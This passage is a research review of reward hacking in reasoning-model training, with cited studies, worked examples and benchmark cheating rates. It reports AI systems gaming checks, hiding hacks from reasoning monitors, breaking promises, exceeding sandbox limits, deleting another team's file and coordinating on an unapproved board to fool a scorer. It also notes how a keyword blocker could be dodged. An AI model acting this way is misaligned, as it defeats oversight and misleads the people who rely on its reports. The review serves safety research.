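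Using several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. If three judges each wrongly accept 5% of bad answers independently, all three will accept about one bad answer in 8,000. If they share a weakness, a model that finds it can fool all three almost every time. The made-up policies fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI made both, so this doesn't show that the trick works across model families. A panel of judges from several developers is a better test. Comparing the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric exposed a problem that its rubric scores had hidden.

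Human readers easily caught the fake refusals because a refusal is obviously not an essay. They are less reliable when a flaw is pleasant or hard to check. Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o in its trial, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites two studies in which reinforcement learning made answers more convincing but not more correct.

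## Reward hacking in the training of reasoning models

A program can grade some tasks without a learned reward model. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, learn mostly from programmed checks of mathematics and code, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Why DeepSeek avoided neural reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its choice of reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero learned to reason from programmed checks alone. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and for programming contests, it ran the code against a set of tests. A second reward of equal weight covered the format of the response. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

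DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this training because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. The hacking counts against the claim that a fixed grader stays accurate during longer training. The difficulty of retraining affects whether graders can keep up with a policy as it improves. DeepSeek could have tried to repair its reward models along the way, but it judged this not worth the trouble when exact checks were available.

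The finished model, R1, also had to be helpful in conversation, which no program can check, so DeepSeek did train a reward model for this, using 66,000 comparisons labeled by its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. To guard against known biases, DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times with the order of the responses randomized, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. It still used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek plots an example in which the helpfulness reward rises while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls.

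In that final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its Codeforces rating also rose, from 1746 to 2029, so the damage in the warning plot did not recur. However, GPT-4 Turbo judged both helpfulness tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the comparisons using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so some of the gain may come from preferences that the two models share. Human voters on the site Chatbot Arena also ranked R1 joint first in January 2025, after an adjustment for style, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

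DeepSeek thus trusted a learned grader for hundreds of steps and a programmed check for thousands. This is good evidence of how far one leading developer trusted learned graders when training its own model. It is weaker evidence about learned graders in general, since DeepSeek was judging the reward models it had at the time, and cost was part of the decision. DeepSeek hoped that someone would build a robust reward model, and said that until then, large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks like writing would remain an open challenge.

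R1-Zero also shows how far a policy can be optimized when its reward is accurate. DeepSeek set the KL penalty very low and replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to where it started. Accuracy on new problems still kept improving. Moving far from the starting policy is therefore dangerous only to the extent that the reward is wrong or incomplete.

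R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward didn't penalize this because it depended only on answers and format. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek found that language mixing got steadily worse during training. It fixed this in R1 by adding a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced performance.

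### How a flawed check takes over training

Many checks accept some wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes what a policy learns when such a check stays fixed. Correct answers can become rarer while the reward rises, even though they earn the same reward as the wrong answers the check accepts.

An invented example with three possible answers shows how. A policy gives the correct answer 5% of the time, a trick that the check accepts 60% of the time, and an answer that the check rejects 35% of the time. Each answer $i$ has a logit $z_i$, a number that determines its probability $p_i$. The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes the logit by

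$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward (here 0.65) and $\eta$ is the size of the step. With $\eta = 1$, the correct answer's logit rises by 0.05 × 0.35, or about 0.02, while the trick's rises by 0.6 × 0.35, or 0.21.

| Answer | Reward | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 5% | 4.8% |
| Trick | 1 | 60% | 69.2% |
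| Rejected | 0 | 35% | 26.1% |

The average reward has risen from 65% to 74%, but the policy is correct slightly less often. The trick gains more than the correct answer because the policy gives it more often. If the correct answer starts at 60% and the trick at 5%, the same formula reduces the trick's share instead. A flawed check can therefore ruin a policy that doesn't yet solve most problems without the trick, but do no harm to one that does.

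Released reasoning models show signs of this kind of training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) asked models to infer a general rule from labeled examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The check tested only whether the answer labeled each example correctly. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, tended to list every train's label instead of giving a rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no RLVR training, didn't do this.

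Those models differ in many other ways, so the paper also reports controlled training experiments. Training with the original check produced the shortcut, and training with an "isomorphic" check eliminated it. The isomorphic check requires the answer to work on problems with the same logical structure, so a list of labels fails when the individual trains change, while a real rule still works.

The direction in which a check errs also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks whose rules are written as executable code, which supplies an exact reward, and seven faulty checks that each corrupted one stage of the reward calculation. Compared with training on the exact reward, training on one overly lenient check lowered the policy's true reward in every repetition, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them. Another lenient check, with a different structure,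 caused a larger loss. Because the true reward comes from code, this experiment avoids the shared blind spots that make gold judges hard to trust.

### Coding agents that went around the test

A policy that writes code can also interfere with the software that checks the code. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in a March 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models during training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces some of the reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote. In one passage, a model proposes making a verification function always return true. In another, a model reasons that the tests only call the main program and check what it returns, so the program can report success immediately and skip the work.

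In these passages, the policy describes the flaw before exploiting it. With the judges that accepted a lone opening brace, by contrast, training could reinforce that output only after the policy happened to produce it. A policy that can figure out how a check works may try a trick it would almost never have produced by chance, so a trick's rarity at the start of training offers less protection.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes several rounds of one such contest. The team trained a coding agent on real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent received a copy of a project with a bug and earned reward for fixing it. Such a copy can accidentally include the project's later history, which contains the fix that human programmers wrote. The team knew about this leak and removed the remotes, branches and tags that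 an agent could use to reach that history.

Late in training, the agent found new ways to get the project's history. It reconnected its copy to GitHub, or downloaded the history again with general tools such as curl. The team kept internet access on, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation, but blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. The team then read transcripts and found that the hacking had effectively stopped.

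The report plots the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, over the course of training with and without this blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the known fixes, so its score included bugs whose fixes it had looked up as well as bugs it had solved. The agent's average number of turns per task grew from 50 to 130 when trained with the blocker, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. The finished model scored about 71% on the benchmark with the leaks closed.

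The two curves show that the same score can mean different things depending on which hacks are possible, but they don't show that every hack is now blocked. The blocker detects a hack by its wording, so a script that assembled a web address from fragments could in principle get past it. The Qwen team's later paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other hacks, including weakening the tests.

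### A penalty that changed only what the model wrote

When a model describes its hacks in its written reasoning, another model can read that reasoning and flag them. Baker and colleagues found, according to Rogero, that subtracting reward for each flag can teach the model to write reasoning that hides its intentions while it continues to hack.

Google found a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking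 became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

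Penalizing a policy for mentioning a hack can leave silent hacking as the most rewarded strategy. Suppose that a passed test earns 1 point, mentioning a hack loses 0.5 points, and the policy solves a hard problem honestly one time in five. Honest work then earns 0.2 on average, an openly discussed hack earns 0.5, and a silent hack earns 1. Raising the penalty to 0.9 would make honest work better than an open hack, but a silent hack would still earn 1, because a penalty on the words alone never applies to it, however large the penalty is.

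This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Mentions of shortcuts were a good sign that the model was taking them as long as it gained nothing by leaving the mentions out, and training on the mentions weakened that connection. In a comparable run at Google, the thoughts were no longer used to compute the reward, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the drop in mentions, although this is only one pair of runs.

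Training against a detector doesn't always ruin it. The lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment read the model's internal activity and stayed useful throughout. It is probably easier for training to change what a model writes without changing its behavior than to do the same with its internal activity, but two results aren't enough to establish this. Google cites its accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unpenalized keeps it informative for monitors, but the original hack still has to be fixed another way.

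### Hacking that spreads to other behavior

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) found that reward hacking can do harm beyond the task on which the model cheats. They studied models that learned to hack environments from Anthropic's production training. By Rogero's account, learning to hack drastically increased other misbehavior, including deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

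That last result bears directly on learned graders. The developers used human feedback to repair damage from a faulty check, and the repair worked in the kind of conversation that such feedback usually covers, so it would have passed a test consisting of ordinary chats.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that misalignment scores rose clearly at about the time a model began to hack, while models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. This suggests that hacking, rather than training alone, caused the change.

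The spread of reward hacking into other bad behavior weakens the claim that developers will notice an exploit and repair the grader before it causes lasting harm. When ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins, a delay in fixing it led to more of these mentions. But if a hack also makes a model more deceptive, repairing the grader may not undo what the model has learned. A model that interferes with monitors also makes the next flaw harder to notice.

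### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic's most successful countermeasure was to tell the model during training that hacking was allowed, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model may still hack, but it is then following instructions, and developers can still see where their checks are weak.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on models that learned by imitating examples. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming problems whose sample solutions all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown. They added an instruction to each training prompt, for example to write code that passes the test shown but breaks on any other input. They then gave the model new problems without the instruction. A solution counted as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passed only the visible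 one.

The inoculated models hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Instructions that had nothing to do with hacking worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing doesn't fully explain the effect.

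One explanation is that the instruction already makes the model likely to cheat, so training on examples of cheating changes it less. Suppose a model chooses between a hack and an honest solution, and produces the hack with probability $p$. Training it to imitate the hack raises the hack's logit in proportion to $1-p$. If the instruction raises $p$ from 1% to 90%, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests.

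But this can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions still protected the Qwen model even though none of them made the untrained model hack at all. *Shallow Beliefs* also found that models that hacked under an inoculating prompt had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never hacked. The paper then tested whether training a model on synthetic documents stating that hacking is compatible with good behavior would give the same protection. The model came to express that belief and defended it in debates, but this did not protect it.

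The method's effectiveness can also depend on small differences in wording. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common countermeasures can leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it. Rogero cites the paper as evidence of gaps in inoculation. Anthropic's researchers recommend the technique only as one defense among several.

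Inoculation, however reliable, does not make the grader more accurate. Wichers and colleagues present it as an alternative to better oversight. Instead of correcting a reward that doesn't match the task, developers change the instructions to match the reward. In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on three narrow datasets that normally cause broad misalignment, with a prompt calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant". The broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the models learned the narrow behavior as well as they did without the prompt.

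Inoculation therefore reduces the harm from graders' errors but doesn't make graders more accurate. It could give developers more time to find and fix an error, but it doesn't show them what a good answer would have been, and training that rewards hacks still goes toward learning hacks instead of the intended task.

### From programmed checks to learned graders

Wang and colleagues treat hacking of human feedback, AI feedback and programmed checks as one phenomenon, which suggests that if policies can hack even an exact check, they will certainly hack a neural network. This pessimistic inference is partly right, because the trains and the downloaded fixes show that even an exact check can reward the wrong thing, and a learned grader also makes prediction errors.

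However, the number of hacks reported for each kind of grader is weak evidence of which kind is more fragile. Developers optimize much harder against checks than against learned graders because they trust checks more. R1-Zero trained against its checks for 26 times as many steps as R1 did against preference rewards. Some of these hacks would also have been easy for a learned grader to catch. For example, an AI grader that reads the whole transcript can detect an agent downloading the answer, which a test suite would miss because it checks only the finished code.

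The Qwen team blocked the downloads, and a stricter check eliminated the lists of labels. Both repairs relied on being able to establish, without asking another model for its opinion, that the check had accepted something wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses this advantage before training begins. It tests a check with many unusual inputs, a technique called fuzzing, to find defects such as accepting printed text as proof that a function works. A developer can write a program that is certainly wrong and see whether it passes. Learned graders may be harder to repair in this way because, although some essays are certainly bad, a policy optimized against a grader tends to find the ones that judges disagree about.

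A programmer can also correct a faulty line in a check without changing its other results. To repair a reward model, developers have to train it on new examples, which can change its scores for unrelated responses, and then test it again. Alternatively, they can replace it with a better one. The weak judge used by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with the majority of their panel 76% to 82% of the time and the strong judge 92%, but nobody had a list of the strong judge's remaining errors to correct.

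An AI grader with a rubric falls between a learned reward model and a programmed check, since developers can rewrite a bad criterion but not the network that interprets it. Programmed checks are also becoming more like learned reward models, because models now write many of them. DeepSeek had a model generate tests for contest problems, then filtered the tests using solutions already known to be right or wrong. The Qwen team had no such solutions for some of its coding tasks, so it generated several candidate tests for each task and kept those that agreed best with a majority of independently generated solutions. If most of those solutions share a misreading of the task, the test will enforce it every time it runs.

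## Whether more capable policies find more of a grader's errors

A fixed reward model might stay accurate through a long training run against one policy but fail quickly against a more capable one, because the more capable policy finds errors that the weaker one missed. Researchers have tested the effect of more capable policies much less than the effect of longer training. Two of the earliest experiments, both from 2022, had conflicting results.

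### Two results from 2022

Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although one might expect a larger policy to overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward, a sign of how far a policy exploits the reward model's errors, was also almost the same. The larger policy started with better answers, gained less from training, and moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps. The results looked similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

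One possible explanation, which Gao and colleagues raise only as a hypothesis, is that training with a KL penalty works like Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior. For the penalized objective, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

The policy's capability enters this formula only through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the probability of each response before training. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and the reward model scores one worthless answer 5 points above all the others. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the starting policy gives the answer once in a billion responses, the optimized policy gives it about once in 45,000. If the starting rate is once in 100,000, the optimized rate is 18%. Capability matters a great deal if it makes overrated answers more common at the start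 or brings training closer to this optimum. A larger policy that only imitates human-written answers more accurately may do neither.

Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak AI judge are consistent with this, since the share of wrong credits rose about as fast for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion. But Gao and colleagues warn that two sizes may be too few to reveal a trend, and that their own policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

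By contrast, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that true reward often fell as agents became more capable. They trained agents in four simulations (road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. Their nine proxy rewards were hand-written formulas with deliberate flaws, not learned graders. True reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain network size.

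In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. As an invented example, suppose that twenty cars on the highway travel at 28 meters per second if the agent's car merges at 25, and at 30 if it never merges. Stopping raises the average speed of all 21 cars from 27.9 to 28.6 meters per second, so the proxy rewards it. Over 840 meters, each of the twenty drivers saves two seconds, while the passengers on the ramp stay stuck.

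A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. In most of the tasks, proxy and true reward were strongly correlated, and the flaw in the traffic proxy did no visible harm with the smaller networks. Capabilities other than network size also mattered. When a traffic agent could control its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell.

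More capable agents didn't always earn less true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without playing.

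The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. A reward model with 12 million parameters probably has many errors that a 1.2-billion-parameter policy can find, so a larger policy adds little. The smaller traffic networks, by contrast, never found the exploit. Gao and colleagues also compared policies at equal divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of training, when the larger ones may have changed more. On this reading, extra capability does harm when a weaker policy can't find the grader's remaining errors. That should be a greater concern with a good grader than with a bad one, because the errors left in a good grader are the hard ones to find. But neither experiment used a policy that could reason about its grader.

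### Policies that model their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can reward hack without being reward-seeking, for example if it learns to skip difficult tests out of habit, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behavior.

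*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, includes a simple case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4.

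A policy can give this answer without any previous reward for the number 4, which is why such a policy could break the older trends. Like the coding agents that described a flaw before exploiting it, it doesn't have to find an overrated response by chance. The skill of inferring what a grader rewards may also carry over from one grader to the next. If a new reward model penalizes length, a policy that infers this can adjust without many rounds of training, while one that has learned to pad its answers gains nothing from the habit.

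### Opposite beliefs about the grader

When the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks. The measure is the difference

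$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer the opposite}) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite},\ \text{users prefer } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the code has feature $f$. If the copies use comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows users instead has a negative gap.

The documents need two parties with opposite tastes because, in early trials with only one party, models tended to assume that the others shared its taste. A shift toward the grader's style could then have been an attempt to please users. The researchers trained the beliefs in instead of stating them in a prompt because capable models suspect that such prompts are tests. When a prompt described a conflict between grader and users, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote code in the users' style.

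They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests and three points of style, the gap in the grader's favor generally grew from early to late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

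Matters of style are harmless, so the researchers repeated the comparison using honesty instead. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then do a coding task that required the tool. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

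| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure and noted that the grader ran unit tests. The checkpoint then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

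The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Its behavior changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. This model's honesty therefore depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which is reassuring if the grader is accurate but alarming if it isn't.

Training a model to hack also made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the unit tests. On short Python tasks, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b favored the grader's preference on comprehensions by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected this model less. The synthetic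 documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

The method has passed a reasonable check. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On the short Python tasks, the measured gaps correctly showed whom each version was trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think the training to please users was too weak to reverse this.

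The increase during o3's training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks. Later checkpoints might also absorb documents better. The researchers found that neither this nor several other explanations accounted for the change, and the nearly flat gaps between the other parties are also evidence against the first explanation.

A larger limitation for the question of whether better policies find more errors is that the researchers supplied the policy's beliefs about its grader. The experiment therefore measures whether a policy acts on those beliefs, but exploiting a real grader also requires a true belief about it.

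Some evidence suggests that models look for such information and use it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between training environments that were easy to hack and those that weren't, and that this difference grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its reward fell. So some of the reward probably depended on that representation, though not necessarily through hacking.

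### Cheating by released models

If capability alone led models to exploit graders, the most capable released models should cheat most. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. Each job could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts. In one case, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight steps, but o3 found a folder of metadata meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps.

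The table gives results for six of the models. "Hard" versions of the jobs require more work but offer the same shortcuts.

| Model | Success, standard | Cheating, standard | Cheating, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
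| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, but only o3 cheated on the standard jobs. Differences in training are a more natural explanation than differences in capability. The two DeepSeek models support this. They share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3 mainly on examples and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero cheated more than V3 in all four families of jobs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also missed V3's fine-tuning, which may itself discourage cheating.

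All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions, where the median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Greater capability can therefore reduce cheating on a given task, because the model solves it honestly more often. But developers also give more capable models harder tasks, which can raise the rate of cheating again.

*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark that Thaman discusses, uses coding tasks with tests that no correct program can pass, so any model that passes has cheated. This makes cheating easy to count, but the benchmark measures what a model does when honest work can't succeed, not whether it takes shortcuts for convenience.

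In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report on cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system within set rules. AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't the target. One task was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and concluded that training methods substantially affect how often models cheat. Its figures are lower bounds, because the AI monitor that checked for cheating may have missed some.

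The rate can still rise within one company's line of models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later test in a simulated environment, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In that test, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

A newer version of Astra has the best score on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to record how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios involving ordinary work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the tracker, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini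 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

In these results, some of the most capable models available cheat least. The individual figures are imprecise (for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but no plausible error could explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Both the model and the task changed between Gray Swan's and AISI's results for the two versions of Astra, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do show that a cheating rate on one kind of work reveals little about the rate on another.

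Cheating also makes capability harder to measure, which complicates any search for a trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working hours, that the model completes with 50% success. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. If undetected cheating raises capability scores, models that cheat more will look more capable, and cheating will appear to be linked to capability even if it isn't.

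Most of these tests also run one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although they rarely did so when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. On new problems, with no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% for agents who had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those whose earlier record had been empty.

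In a group of agents, only one has to find a grader's error. If 100 agents each had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did, and the others could then copy it. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

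### What a low cheating rate can mean

None of these rates measures the accuracy of a reward model. Most of the tests use programmed checks, and the models aren't training while they take them. The rates reflect habits that training has left behind, combined with the opportunities in a particular test. A detected cheating rate is roughly a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{notices a flaw}) \times P(\text{uses it, once noticed}) \times P(\text{monitor detects it})$$

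Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weak model finds 10% of the flaws and exploits 60% of those it finds, while a strong model finds 90% and exploits 1% of those. A perfect monitor would find the weak model exploiting 6% of all the flaws and the strong model 0.9%. The strong model exploits fewer flaws although it finds nine times as many. If the strong model were then trained against a grader with such flaws, even its rare exploits would earn reward, and training could make them common.

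A low cheating rate might come from better graders. If developers close the loopholes in their training environments, cheating earns no reward there and the policy doesn't learn to do it. A low rate can also reflect a well-built test. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and added stricter checks, cheating across the same 13 models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant change in success.

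Training might also discourage cheating directly, so that a model finds the shortcut but doesn't use it. Developers hope for this, and the two Claude 4.5 models' cheating rates of zero on Thaman's standard jobs are consistent with it. Their rates rose slightly on the hard versions. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but no model's rate in the study fell.

Or the model may recognize the test. A reward-seeking model that believes a grader is checking for honesty will be honest, so we can't tell it apart by its score from a model that would be honest anyway. Asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time.

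METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt. It thought that OpenAI's monitoring and its practice of not training against the model's written reasoning would probably also expose worse misbehavior. A future model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to evade detection. METR says that tests before release can't rule this out, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to check.

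## Limiting the policy's drift and pooling reward models

Developers can protect against a reward model's errors without collecting new labels. They can keep the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model is most accurate. They can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores, so that one model's mistake counts for less.

### What a KL penalty does to the policy

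The usual limit on drift is the KL penalty. As noted earlier, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the starting policy reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call this result the foundation of DPO and its relatives. To prove it, take logarithms, which gives $r = \tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\log Z$. Putting that in place of $r$ turns the objective into

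$$\tau \log Z(x) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy can't change the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The formula also shows that a stronger penalty shrinks good and bad changes alike, because the penalty contains no information about where the grader is wrong. A lead of 1 point multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^{1/\tau}$, whether the lead comes from quality or from grader error. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

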